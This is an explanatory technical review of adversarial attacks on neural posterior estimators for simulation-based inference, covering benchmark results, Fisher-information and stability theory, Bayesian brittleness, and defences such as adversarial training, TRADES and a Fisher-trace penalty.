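SIR is the standard textbook model of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. In the spatial version, the infection starts at three random places and spreads between neighbouring cells. The VAE task uses a trained decoder as the simulator, and an NPE network learns to recover the decoder's three hidden variables from the image.

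The six budgets are scaled to the spread of the simulated data, so the same relative budget can be small compared with the noise in one task and large in another. In the Lotka–Volterra and VAE tasks, the attacker's largest change is shorter than the noise already in every observation. In the Hodgkin–Huxley task, it is about 26 times as long as the noise, and even the smallest budget, 1.83, exceeds the typical noise. The change can still be hard to see, because a budget of 36.5 spread evenly over 200 readings shifts each by about 2.6 millivolts, while the trace swings by 75 millivolts or more during a spike.

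Even a small perturbation can be very unlikely to arise from random noise. In the VAE task, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in any single direction, so an attacker who puts the whole budget of 0.5 into one direction moves the image ten standard deviations.

### Aimed and random changes of the same size

Gloeckler and colleagues trained each network on 100,000 simulations and attacked 10,000 held-out observations at every budget. For comparison, they added a random perturbation of the same length to each observation. The attack moved the posterior further than random noise in every task and at every budget. The average divergence was several orders of magnitude larger under attack in every task except the linear Gaussian one.

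An attack will do more damage than a random change of the same length, because the random change is spread over all directions, including many that do not matter. For small δ, the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the network's own Fisher information. An attack of length ε can reach ½ε²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, while a random change of that length reaches, on average, ½ε² times the average eigenvalue. Since the eigenvalues are non-negative, their average is at least λ/d, where d is the number of values in the observation. Under this formula, an attack can therefore beat random noise by at most a factor of d.

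The limit on the gap is 10 in the linear Gaussian task, and the real gap should be smaller because nearly every direction is about equally informative about some parameter. In the SIR task, the limit is 50. A gap of several orders of magnitude is larger than the formula allows, so the attacker must be reaching inputs some distance from x where the network's output changes much faster than at x. Measuring the network's sensitivity only at the clean observation would therefore underestimate the danger.

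An instrument's ordinary noise, like the random baseline, is unlikely to point in one of the damaging directions, so a network that is easy to attack may still work well for years in a laboratory where nobody attacks it. Accidental mismatches between simulator and reality can also be harmful, but researchers study them with different tests. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, for example, measures how accuracy declines as the noise or structure of the data departs from the training conditions.

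### Loss of coverage

The divergences are hard to interpret on their own. Their averages at the largest budget range from about a nat or less in one task to thousands of nats in another, and a few extreme observations can dominate an average. Expected coverage avoids this problem because each observation counts only as a hit or a miss.

A network with one unknown shows how the two measures are related. Suppose its posterior is Gaussian and calibrated. If an attack shifts the centre of the posterior and leaves the width alone, coverage falls as follows:

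| Shift, in standard deviations | Divergence, in nats | Coverage of the 90% region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9% |

Once the divergence reaches five nats, the stated 90% region is almost always wrong, so a divergence of a thousand nats is little worse for someone who relies on the region.

Gloeckler and colleagues found that under stronger attacks the networks became overconfident about the wrong parameter values, and coverage was poor. Random perturbations of the same size did much less harm. Users would have had no warning from the overconfident posteriors, whereas posteriors that had only widened would have kept or increased their coverage and shown users that the data had become less informative.

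Coverage here means that the credible region contains the parameter that generated the clean observation. Exact Bayesian inference on the altered observation could also miss that parameter, because the simulator's noise model doesn't include an attacker. A loss of coverage therefore measures harm to the user, but doesn't by itself show that the network computed the wrong posterior.

### Running the simulator on the attacked answer

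A posterior predictive check is better suited to finding errors in the network. The tester draws parameters from the network's posterior, runs the simulator on them, and compares the results with the observation. If the simulator could plausibly produce x+δ, parameters drawn from the exact posterior for x+δ should generate data that look like x+δ, even if that posterior is far from the one for x.

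Gloeckler and colleagues ran the check on one held-out observation in each of five tasks, leaving out only the linear Gaussian one. The simulated data matched neither the clean observation nor the altered one. In a voltage recording with a single spike, the alteration was barely visible, but parameters drawn from the network's new posterior produced traces with two spikes. A neuroscientist relying on this posterior would have inferred cell properties that the recording contradicts.

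The check is less conclusive when the simulator cannot produce the altered observation. In the SIR example, the attacker's change made infections rise again near the end, after they had almost reached zero. The model does not allow a second rise, and its noise, which is proportional to the number of infections, is too small at that point to produce one. The attacker has deliberately created model misspecification. No parameters reproduce the curve, so even an exact posterior would fail the check.

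These pictures are examples, and the study doesn't report how often the check fails across all 10,000 attacked observations. Running it routinely would catch an attack like the one on the voltage trace. To evade it, an attacker would have to find a wrong posterior whose simulations still resemble the data, and Gloeckler and colleagues did not try this.

### A nerve circuit in a crab

The benchmark simulators are small, so Gloeckler and colleagues also tested a problem that neuroscientists work on. They used a simulator of the pyloric network, a circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis*. It has three model neurons connected by seven synapses. Its 31 parameters are eight unknown membrane conductances per neuron, which determine how easily particular currents flow through the cell's membrane, and one parameter per synapse.

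Two earlier studies applied NPE to this circuit, with 18 million and 9 million simulations. Both first reduced the voltage traces to summary statistics that experts chose. Gloeckler and colleagues gave the network the traces themselves, keeping every hundredth reading to save memory. Each observation consisted of three traces of 800 readings, or 2,400 numbers.

They drew 8 million parameter settings from the prior, ran the simulator on each and discarded those that gave physiologically implausible activity, which left about 750,000 simulations. A convolutional network processed each trace, another network combined the three results into 100 features, and a masked autoregressive flow turned these into a posterior. The tests used another 10,000 simulations.

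Traces simulated from the network's posterior closely matched the observation on clean data but not after the attack. The attack also changed the posterior greatly, and the network was then overconfident, as measured by coverage. If the budget was scaled as in the benchmarks, the largest attack, spread evenly over the 2,400 readings, would change each by about 0.04 standard deviations. This is less than a third of the figure for the single nerve cell, because a perturbation of the same total length is spread over twelve times as many readings.

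The pyloric example shows that the weakness isn't confined to small simulators or to networks trained on only 100,000 examples. It is weaker evidence about the earlier studies of the circuit, because their networks received summaries of the traces, not the raw traces. A summary such as the number of spikes will usually stay the same when every reading moves by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. An attacker would need to find a small change in the trace that changes the summaries a lot, and well-chosen summaries may not allow one. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that experts can design summaries to withstand particular perturbations, but they tested only networks that learn their own features.

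### Which networks and which observations are vulnerable?

Gloeckler and colleagues tested whether more flexible networks are more vulnerable to attack, since a flow can represent far more complicated functions than a Gaussian can. They compared five types of output distribution: a Gaussian with independent components, a Gaussian with correlations, a mixture of Gaussians, the masked autoregressive flow, and a spline flow, which bends the distribution with piecewise curves. They trained each type on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations.

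All five output types were about equally easy to attack, with minor exceptions when training data were scarce. The comparison slightly favours the more complicated networks, because the attacker can compute the divergence exactly for a Gaussian but has to estimate it for a flow. Even so, the results give little reason to think a simpler output would be safer. In the linear Gaussian task, where the exact posterior is available, training on too few simulations made every type easier to attack.

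The attacker's choice of objective also made little difference, with some exceptions. Maximising the divergence in either direction gave similar results except at larger budgets, as expected in theory, because the two directions agree for small changes. Attacks based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions through the average similarity of their samples, had a similar effect in some tasks but were much weaker in the SIR and Lotka–Volterra tasks. Gloeckler and colleagues suspect that they set the similarity scale badly, which can make the gradient vanish. The attack that pushes probability away from the true parameter strongly reduced coverage, as intended.

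The damage depended heavily on the size of the budget and on the individual network. Gloeckler and colleagues examined the parameters that had generated the observations on which the attack worked best. In the SIR task, these parameters differed between types of network, with some overlap between similar types such as the two Gaussian ones. This suggests that much of the damage comes from errors specific to each network, because attacks that mainly exploited the simulator should have worked best at roughly the same parameters for every network.

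This evidence is weaker than it might look, because it compares five types of network, not several copies of one type trained from different random starts. It also concerns where the vulnerable observations lie, not whether a perturbation designed for one network fools another. An average of ten separately trained flows was about as easy to attack as a single flow, so differences between networks evidently do not stop an attacker who can compute gradients through all of them together.

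Many of the vulnerable observations came from parameters in the middle of the prior, where training data are plentiful, as well as from its thinly sampled edges. Gloeckler and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, weaknesses in the particular networks and sensitive regions in the simulator, but their data are not enough to distinguish between them.

The finding is less surprising given the geometry of the data. An SIR epidemic has two parameters, so its noise-free curves form a two-dimensional surface in a 50-dimensional space. Simulating more epidemics with typical parameters adds training data on this surface and in a thin layer of noise around it, but most directions lead out of that layer. A typical observation can therefore be close to inputs on which the network has had no training. For the same reason, a user can't screen out attacks by checking that the estimated parameters fall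 in a well-sampled range.

### Gaps since 2023

A limited search for later work found no independent replication of these experiments, no black-box attack on an NPE network, and no physical attack, meaning one that interferes with a measurement rather than editing the numbers afterwards. Dax and co-authors had tested the adversarial robustness of a network for gravitational-wave signals before the ICML study, as Gloeckler and colleagues note. Other recent research on attacking Bayesian inference has different targets, such as the data behind an inference in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026). Tampering with that data can mislead a user even when the posterior is computed exactly.

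The lack of black-box results is probably due more to a lack of attempts than to any difficulty. An attacker who can query the network for the density at chosen parameter values can estimate a gradient by changing one number in the observation at a time. For a trace of 200 readings, this takes 201 queries per step, or about 40,000 for 200 steps. The network answers each query in one pass, so it can handle that many quickly. Many simulators are also public, so the attacker could train a substitute network and transfer the attack. Whether this works depends on how similar two networks trained on the same simulator are, and the comparison of vulnerable observations gives only weak evidence about that.

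Two related methods are also untested, and Gloeckler and colleagues leave them to future work. Neural likelihood estimation trains a network to approximate p(x|θ), and neural ratio estimation trains one to approximate p(x|θ)/p(x). In both, the user multiplies the network's output by the prior and usually runs MCMC to sample from the result. The MCMC step offers no obvious protection, because the likelihood or ratio it uses comes from the network under attack. A long chain would converge to whatever wrong posterior the altered observation produces.

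Physical attacks look harder than those in the study, where the attacker always knows the complete clean observation, including its noise, and can change each number independently. Someone interfering with an electrode would have to act during the recording, without knowing the noise to come, and the equipment would filter the interference before it reached the file. The attacker in these experiments most closely resembles a person or program with access to the stored data and a copy of the network.

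## Has the network failed, or has the true posterior moved?

Most attacks on neural posterior estimators maximise KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x+δ)), which compares the network's estimates only with each other. To tell whether a large value is the network's error, a tester has to know how far the exact posterior moves under the same δ.

### How fast a posterior moves with the data

For a small δ, the argument behind the MCMC defence of VAEs already gave the answer in terms of the Fisher information F:

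KL(p(θ|x)‖p(θ|x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The first-order term vanishes, so the second derivatives of log p(θ|x) with respect to x determine the result. Because p(θ|x) integrates to 1 for every x, the average of these second derivatives is −E[ssᵀ], where s is the gradient of log p(θ|x) with respect to x and θ is drawn from p(θ|x). This gives F = E[ssᵀ].

The same derivation works for the network's distribution, giving a matrix F_q to compare with F_p, the matrix for the exact posterior. A small attack δ reveals a fault in the network if δᵀF_qδ is much larger than δᵀF_pδ. A tester can estimate F_q by sampling from the network and differentiating its log-density, but estimating F_p requires the exact posterior.

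Gloeckler and colleagues work out F_p for a linear Gaussian model. The parameters have a Gaussian prior with covariance Σ₀, and the observation is x = Aθ + b plus Gaussian noise with covariance Λ. The posterior covariance is Σ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + AᵀΛ⁻¹A)⁻¹, which is the same for every x. Changing the data therefore moves only the posterior mean, by ΣAᵀΛ⁻¹δ, and the divergence is

KL = ½ δᵀ(Λ⁻¹AΣAᵀΛ⁻¹)δ

The matrix in brackets is F_p, so in this model the formula is exact for a δ of any size. The worst change of length ε points along the eigenvector of F_p with the largest eigenvalue λ, and for that change the formula gives ½λε².

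If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ in every measurement, then F_p = AΣAᵀ/σ⁴. The matrix AΣAᵀ describes how uncertain the posterior still is about the noise-free observation. Its variance cannot exceed σ² in any direction, because the measurement alone already pins the noise-free value down that well. So λ is at most 1/σ², and

KL ≤ ε²/(2σ²)

The limit does not depend on the prior, the matrix A or the number of measurements.

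If a parameter θ has prior N(0, 1) and we observe one measurement x = θ + noise, with noise σ = 0.1, the exact posterior has mean x/1.01 and standard deviation 0.0995. An attacker who changes x by 0.1 moves the posterior mean by 0.099, or about one standard deviation, which gives a KL divergence of 0.50 nats between the old and new posteriors. With an instrument ten times as accurate (σ = 0.01), the same change would give a KL divergence of 50 nats.

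The linear task among the benchmarks also has σ = 0.1, and its largest budget is 2.13. The exact posterior can then move by up to 2.13²/(2 × 0.1²), or about 227 nats, even if the network makes no error. This is a shift of 21 standard deviations, so perfect inference on the altered data would exclude the parameters that generated the clean data. The real task comes very close to this limit, because any diagonal entry of A of size 1 or more gives 99% of it.

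Gloeckler and colleagues compared their attacks on the networks with attacks on the exact posterior for this task. Attacks on most of the networks with enough training simulations caused about as much divergence as the best attack on the exact posterior. Most of the attack's effect on a well-trained network was therefore correct inference from altered data. The estimates from mixtures of Gaussians and spline flows moved less than the exact posterior, and Gloeckler and colleagues suggest that the attack may have been too weak or the networks too smooth. Excessive smoothness would also be an error, but an attack designed to cause large movements cannot reveal it.

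### Nonlinear simulators have no such limit

With a nonlinear simulator and the same kind of noise, F_p is still the posterior covariance of the noise-free observation divided by σ⁴. But that covariance can now be much larger than σ², because two very different explanations may fit the data equally well.

Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, use a prior with two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, and an observation equal to θ plus noise. They show that the most probable value of θ jumps from one peak to the other as the observation crosses zero, while the posterior distribution changes continuously.

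The posterior can change continuously but still very fast. Suppose the peaks are so narrow that θ is effectively either −1 or 1, and σ = 0.1. At x = 0 the two values are equally probable, but at x = 0.02 the probability of θ = 1 is 98%. The divergence between these posteriors is 1.3 nats, compared with only 0.02 under the linear formula. The exact posterior changes this quickly with no network involved. However, x = 0 lies ten standard deviations from both possible values of θ, so the simulator would almost never produce it.

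### A small average error and a large worst case

Suppose each observation in the earlier single-parameter example, with σ = 0.1, also comes with 1,000 irrelevant numbers, such as readings from sensors in another building. In the training simulations, each of these numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The exact posterior does not depend on them. Suppose also that the network gets the width of the posterior right but has learned a spurious weight of 0.1 on every irrelevant input, so its mean is x/1.01 + 0.1(u₁ + … + u₁₀₀₀).

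| Cause of the shift in the network's mean | Typical shift, in posterior standard deviations | Divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation of the irrelevant inputs | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Random change of length 0.1 in those inputs | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Worst change of length 0.1 in those inputs | 3.2 | 5.05 |

The exact posterior stays the same in all of these cases, so any movement in the network's posterior is error. The worst change adds about 0.003 to every irrelevant input, a third of that input's ordinary variation. The thousand small effects all have the same sign and add up, whereas the effects of a random change mostly cancel. A change of length 0.1 in this worst direction is ten standard deviations, although no single input looks unusual.

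A routine calibration check would barely reveal the fault, because on clean data the network's 90% regions contain the true parameter 88% of the time. Under the worst change to the input, that falls to 7%.

Chance alone could explain the spurious weights, since a linear network fitted by least squares to about 11,000 simulations would pick up weights of roughly this size. Ten times as many simulations would reduce both the average and worst-case errors about tenfold. If instead the irrelevant inputs varied half as much during training, the chance weights would double, the average error would stay at 0.05 nats, and the worst-case error would rise to about 20 nats. A low training loss therefore doesn't limit how much error an attacker can cause.

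### Stability theorems for the exact posterior

A problem is well-posed, in the modern reading of Hadamard's 1902 definition, if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (Latz, 2019) shows that Bayesian inference is well-posed under mild conditions. The simulator can be a black box with unknown properties, as long as the data consist of finitely many numbers with ordinary Gaussian noise. A small enough change in the data then changes the posterior as little as one likes, in total variation and several other distances.

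This is reassuring, but as Latz acknowledges, continuity alone isn't enough to calculate how far the posterior will move under a given change. The network with 1,000 spurious weights is also continuous in its input, so we can't use continuity to distinguish it from the exact posterior. Latz needs restrictive assumptions only for the KL divergence, which is the measure most attack studies use.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, does provide rates. Let Φ(θ) be the misfit, meaning the negative log-likelihood of the observed data with a constant added if needed so that it is never negative. The evidence is then Z, the average of exp(−Φ) over the prior. If altering the data changes the misfit from Φ to Φ′, the total variation distance between the two posteriors satisfies

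TV ≤ (1/Z) × the average of |Φ(θ) − Φ′(θ)| over the prior

Sprungk proves similar bounds for the KL divergence and two other distances. The bounds hold very generally but are very loose. When the thermometer reads 22 °C, Z is 0.09. For a change to 22.1 °C, the formula limits total variation to about 9, but total variation can't exceed 1, and its true value is 0.07. Sprungk describes the results as qualitative, and a tester could not use them to decide whether an attack had exposed an error.

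The bounds are more useful for showing where exact inference becomes sensitive. Sprungk's bound for a changed prior also has the evidence, Z, in the denominator, and the thermometer example shows why. Suppose someone moves one millionth of the prior's probability into a narrow spike at 26 °C. If the thermometer reads 22 °C, the spike makes no practical difference. If it reads 26 °C, six prior standard deviations above the expected temperature, the spike receives 80% of the posterior probability, because Z is only about 0.00000025 under the original prior.

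An upper bound that grows as the evidence Z shrinks shows only that sensitivity can increase. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds that also divide by the evidence. They conclude that sensitivity to changes in the prior or the misfit will in general increase as the evidence falls to zero.

There are exceptions when only the data change. In the thermometer model, raising the reading by 0.1 °C from either 22 °C or 26 °C raises the estimate by 0.08 °C. Evidence is also an imperfect measure of how concentrated a posterior is. By a lemma of Cvetković and Lie, adding a positive constant to the misfit lowers the evidence without changing the posterior. Low evidence is a reason to suspect that the exact posterior is steep, but not proof.

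### A guarantee for the network at one observation

Training controls the network's average error, while a user cares about the error on one observation. Altekrüger and colleagues connect the two. They measure error with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, in the units of θ. For an observation x, their proof shows that the distance between p(θ|x) and q(θ|x) is at most

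(L + C)·r + 2η/(S_n·rⁿ·a)

The quantities are:

- η, the network's average error over simulated observations
- n, the number of values in an observation
- a, the probability density of this particular observation under the simulator
- L, the Lipschitz constant of the network's samples with respect to the observation, in a region around x
- C, the Lipschitz constant of the exact posterior in the same region
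- S_n, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions
- r, the radius of a ball around x, which can be anything up to a/(2K), where K is the steepest slope of the density anywhere

The density is at least a/2 throughout the ball, so a simulated observation lands there with probability at least S_n·rⁿ·a/2. The network's error must be no more than the second term somewhere in the ball, because otherwise the ball alone would push the average error above η. Moving from that point back to x adds at most (L + C)·r to the error.

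The guarantee is weaker for improbable observations, for two reasons. When a is small, the density could fall to zero nearby, so the ball has to be small. The simulator also rarely produces anything inside the ball, so the error there can be very large even if the average error is η. At the largest radius allowed, the second term grows like 1/aⁿ⁺¹ as a falls.

The bound is also harder to tighten when there are more measurements. With the radius that Altekrüger and colleagues choose, it shrinks in proportion to η^(1/(n+1)), where n is the number of measurements. Halving the bound requires an average error 4 times smaller for one measurement, 2,048 times smaller for ten, and about 3 × 10⁶⁰ times smaller for a voltage trace of 200 readings. The theorem shows that a network with bounded steepness becomes accurate at every possible observation as its average error goes to zero, but it gives almost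 no guarantee for a network that anyone could train on such a trace.

Altekrüger and colleagues extend the bound to attacks. The distance between p(θ|x) and q(θ|x+δ) is at most C·ε plus the bound for the altered observation. The first term limits how far the exact posterior may move, and the second limits the network's error at x+δ. The second term depends on the density of x+δ, which the attacker chooses, so the guarantee is weakest at the low-density observations attackers are most likely to pick. In the example with irrelevant inputs, starting from an observation where they are all zero, the worst change of length 0.1 lowers the density by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹.

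Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that the bound covers the worst case and is not always practical, and they leave open whether it is tight. Normalizing flows are also trained to minimize the KL divergence, not the Wasserstein distance. The researchers expect a small KL divergence to make the Wasserstein distance small in practice, and they confirmed this for a flow on a two-dimensional problem. However, the theorem they cite for the link does not strictly apply to flows.

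### Network error and misspecification in the benchmarks

Network error is the gap between q(θ|x+δ) and p(θ|x+δ), the exact posterior for the altered data. Misspecification is a fault in the match between simulator and data, and it can make p(θ|x+δ) itself misleading. Total variation allows a tester to put a floor under the network error, because it obeys the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not:

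network error at x+δ ≥ movement of q − movement of p − network error at x

For the network with 1,000 irrelevant inputs, the worst change to the input moves the network's posterior q by 0.89 and leaves the true posterior p unchanged. The network's error on clean data is typically about 0.1, so its error on the changed input must be at least about 0.8.

Measuring how far the true posterior p has moved requires a likelihood and takes time. Gloeckler and colleagues had a likelihood for three of their nonlinear tasks (SIR, Lotka–Volterra and the VAE decoder). For each observation, they ran 100 MCMC chains from starting points drawn from the prior. They then fitted a flow to the results and used it to propose moves for a second MCMC run, which produced the final samples.

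In the VAE task the altered image hardly changed the exact posterior, yet the network's estimate moved a long way, probably for the same reason as in the example with irrelevant inputs. The largest allowed perturbation is ten times the noise level, so with a linear decoder the exact posterior could move by up to 50 nats. But the decoder has only three hidden variables, so near any image only about three of the 784 directions carry information about them. The attack evidently changed the image along other directions, which the network should have ignored. Gloeckler and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Lotka–Volterra task.

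In the SIR task, by contrast, the exact posterior moved substantially. The attacker had added a late second rise in infections that was small in absolute terms but very large relative to the noise. If the curve has fallen to 0.01, adding 0.1 makes the value eleven times as large. On the logarithmic scale, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, that is a jump of 12 standard deviations. Exact inference can account for this reading only by moving to parameters that fit the rest of the curve worse.

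The SIR attack therefore caused both problems. The exact posterior moved because the simulator could not reproduce the altered data, and the network's answers often looked arbitrary instead of following that movement. Networks trained with a penalty on F_q did follow the exact posterior's general movement, though with wider distributions. Replacing the network with MCMC would remove the network error, but the posterior would still come from a model that cannot reproduce the data.

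Gloeckler and colleagues also used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the network's posteriors with MCMC's on 100 randomly chosen pairs of clean and altered observations. The two agreed fairly well on the clean data and much less well on the altered data. This is the best direct evidence that the attacks cause real inference errors, because it compares two posterior estimates for the same altered observation. It covers only the tasks with a usable likelihood, and the discrepancies cannot be converted into nats. For the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron and the crab's nerve circuit, the only evidence of network error is still the failed posterior predictive checks.

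### Exact Bayesian inference can be brittle too

All of this treats the exact posterior as the standard of correctness, but Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan have argued that it can be unreliable, a problem they called Bayesian brittleness. As Sprungk summarises their results, arbitrarily small changes to the likelihood model can move a posterior answer to nearly any value the prior allowed, however much data there is. These changes are to the model, while the data stay fixed.

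Suppose the thermometer's display has two decimals and shows 22.00. Under the ordinary model, the chance of seeing exactly 22.00 is at most 0.8% at any temperature. A second model is identical except that the thermometer shows 22.01 instead of 22.00 whenever the room is below 23 °C. At every temperature the two models' predictions differ by at most 0.8% in total variation, and a laboratory would need hundreds of readings to tell them apart. But under the second model a reading of 22.00 proves that the room is at 23 °C or above, while under the original model the same reading gives that a probability of 0.09%.

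Collecting more readings doesn't help, because someone altering the model can rule out the exact list of readings that occurred. Any particular long list is less probable than a single reading, so ruling it out takes an even smaller alteration.

Sprungk replies that the result depends on how one measures the size of a change. The altered model is close to the original in total variation, but its log-likelihood for a reading of 22.00 is minus infinity at every temperature below 23 °C. Sprungk measures changes in the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior, and by that measure the alteration is infinitely large. His stability theorem and the brittleness results are therefore compatible. Which one matters in practice depends on the kind of modelling error one is worried about.

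The brittleness example looks contrived if the scientist is honest, because no physical thermometer would skip a single number and the person who altered the model had to know the reading in advance. It is less contrived if someone else supplies the likelihood after seeing the data, which could happen with a network that takes a list of prior and likelihood terms as input. Even a network that computed the posterior exactly would then return whatever answer that person had chosen.

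One partial remedy is to condition on less precise data. If the user conditions only on the reading being between 21.5 and 22.5 °C, the altered model gives the same posterior as the original, because 22.00 and 22.01 both fall in that range. This posterior is somewhat wider, with a standard deviation of about 0.50 °C instead of 0.45 °C.

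## Which changes to training make a posterior estimator less sensitive, and what do they cost?

Rounding the thermometer's reading gave a wider posterior that was harder to manipulate. Gloeckler and colleagues tested three ways to make a similar trade-off when training networks for neural posterior estimation (NPE). All three reduced the damage from PGD attacks, but training took longer and the posteriors became wider.

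### Three losses

Ordinary NPE minimises the average of −log q(θ|x) over simulated pairs of θ and x. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues developed for image classifiers, minimises the average of the worst case instead:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log q(θ|x+δ)

Adversarial training runs an inner attack on every simulated pair (θ, x) to search for the change to x that makes the true θ least probable under the network, then trains the network on the altered observation. Both steps can use the true θ because the simulator supplied it. The network then converges to the posterior for data in which an attacker has already altered every observation, rather than to the simulator's posterior.

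This loss widens the estimated posterior in the one-parameter example, where θ has a standard Gaussian prior and x equals θ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. An attacker who can move x by 0.1 will always push the network's estimate further from θ. The best Gaussian network under this loss therefore outputs a standard deviation of about 0.19, nearly twice the exact 0.0995, even on clean data.

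Zhang and co-authors proposed the second loss, TRADES, also for classifiers. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on movement:

−log q(θ|x) + β KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x+δ))

An inner attack again generates δ, but the penalty does not depend on the true θ. It applies to any change in the network's estimated posterior, including changes that exact inference would also produce. The researcher sets the penalty strength β according to how much accuracy on unperturbed data they will give up for a more stable estimate.

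Both losses require attacking every observation in every pass through the training data. Gloeckler and colleagues used 20 PGD steps per attack, and with a normalizing flow TRADES also has to estimate the divergence by sampling. Their third loss avoids these attacks by adding βλ to the ordinary loss, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Fisher information. The worst small change of length ε to an observation moves the network's posterior by about ½ε²λ nats, so the added term penalises the worst small attack.

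### How to compute the Fisher penalty cheaply

A voltage recording of 200 readings gives a 200 × 200 matrix F for each observation, and the work of finding its largest eigenvalue, λ, grows with the cube of the number of readings. Estimates of λ from a few random samples also tend to be too high. Gloeckler and colleagues instead penalise the trace of F, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. No eigenvalue of F is negative, so the trace is never smaller than λ.

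The trace is easy to estimate because it equals the average squared length of the gradient of log q(θ|x) with respect to x, over θ drawn from the network's own posterior. Nobody has to build the matrix. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 512 simulated pairs and compute the ordinary NPE loss.
2. For each observation in the batch, draw five values of θ from the network's current posterior.
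3. For each draw, differentiate log q(θ|x) with respect to x, square the components and add them up. Average over the draws and the batch to get the estimated trace.
4. Differentiate this estimate with respect to the network's weights. Combine 85% of the result with 15% of the running average from earlier steps.
5. Update the weights using the gradient of the ordinary loss plus β times the new running average.

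The running average reuses earlier samples, which are still informative because the network changes little between steps. It stores one gradient for the whole network instead of a matrix for every observation. With the published weights, though, it smooths only lightly. If the noise in successive steps is independent, the average removes about a quarter of the noise variance, roughly the same effect as drawing seven samples instead of five.

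Gloeckler and colleagues tested these shortcuts by training a Gaussian network on the VAE decoder task, where they could compute F exactly. Training took five hours with the exact largest eigenvalue and less than two minutes with the approximation. Both gave similar robustness at small penalty strengths. At larger strengths, the trace reduced the attack's effect more, as one would expect, because it is always at least as large as λ.

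### What the defences achieved

All three defences made the networks much harder to attack on the six benchmark simulators, and the Fisher penalty did about as well as the other two. The training times are for a masked autoregressive flow with 100,000 simulations, averaged over the tasks.

| Training method | Time | Relative to ordinary NPE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NPE | 60 s | 1 |
| Fisher penalty | 250 s | about 4 |
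| Adversarial training | 770 s | about 13 |
| TRADES | 2,790 s | about 46 |

Gloeckler and colleagues also repeated their posterior predictive plots with the defended networks. Simulations drawn from the attacked posterior looked realistic again with the Fisher penalty, but less so with adversarial training and TRADES. Each plot shows a single observation, so the plots are weaker evidence than the averages.

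The comparison depends on settings that the researchers chose by hand after initial experiments. For the Fisher penalty, β ranged from 0.001 in the linear Gaussian task to 100 in the Hodgkin–Huxley task. Part of this range comes from units, because the Fisher information is measured per squared unit of x. If the data are multiplied by 10, β must be multiplied by 100 to have the same effect. The largest budget for the Hodgkin–Huxley task is 94 times the one for the Lotka–Volterra task, so β would need to be about 8,800 times as large, and the chosen values differ by a factor of 10,000. Standardising the data first would narrow the range, but researchers would still have to search it, and the 250 seconds do not include the search.

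The penalty also worked on the simulator of the crab's nerve circuit, with β = 100 and only one sample of θ per observation. After an attack, the posterior stayed close to the one for the clean traces, and simulations from it matched the data. The defended network was underconfident even under strong attacks. On the benchmarks, too, credible regions tended to contain the true parameter more often than their stated level.

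### The penalty as extra measurement noise

In the one-parameter example the effect of the penalty can be worked out exactly. Let the network return a Gaussian with mean wx and variance s, where training chooses w and s. Its Fisher information is F = w²/s, the same for every x. The average loss over simulations, leaving out a constant, is

½ log s + (1 − 2w + w²(1 + σ²))/(2s) + βw²/s

Moving the last term into the bracket adds 2βw² to the numerator. This gives the ordinary NPE loss for an instrument whose noise variance is σ² + 2β instead of σ². The best network therefore outputs the exact posterior for that noisier instrument, with w = 1/(1 + σ² + 2β) and s = 1 − w.

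The table gives the results for σ² = 0.01. The cost is the average divergence, on clean data, from the exact posterior to the network's posterior.

| β | Standard deviation of the posterior | Sensitivity F | Effect of moving x by 0.1 | Cost on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 99 | 0.50 nats | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 82 | 0.41 nats | 0.008 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 32 | 0.16 nats | 0.22 nats |
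| 0.1 | 0.42 | 3.9 | 0.02 nats | 1.04 nats |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.0008 nats | 1.94 nats |

As β grows without limit, the network's output approaches the prior whatever the data, and the information it loses about θ approaches 2.31 nats, which is all that x carries. Gloeckler and colleagues note that the same limit applies to networks in general, because the prior is the best output that does not depend on x.

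Collecting more simulations doesn't remove this bias. Their training algorithm averages both the ordinary loss and the penalty over the simulations, so the extra variance of 2β stays. This agrees with the main text of their study, where they say that the penalty changes the answer even with infinite data. In an appendix, they say that the extra width disappears as the number of simulations grows, but the derivation there sums the ordinary loss and averages the penalty, so the penalty counts for less and less.

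In the row for β = 0.01, the robustness comes mostly from a wider posterior. The variance s almost triples, while w falls only from 0.990 to 0.971. An attacker who moves x by 0.1 still moves the posterior mean by 0.097, compared with 0.099 for the undefended network. The divergence is smaller because the wider posterior overlaps more with its shifted copy. Someone who uses only the posterior mean would therefore gain almost nothing from this defense. The undefended network was also already exact in this example, so all of its sensitivity was a correct response to the evidence.

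### Where robustness is nearly free

The trade-off is much better when the network has learned a false pattern. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant readings, chance in the training data gave each reading a weight of about 0.1, and the worst change of length 0.1 caused an error of 5.05 nats. In a linear network the penalty acts like ridge regression and adds 2β, here 0.002, to the variance of every input before the weights are fitted. The relevant measurement x has a variance of about 1, so its weight barely changes. The irrelevant readings have a variance of only 0.0001, so the penalty increases their variance 21-fold and shrinks their weights by a factor of about 21.

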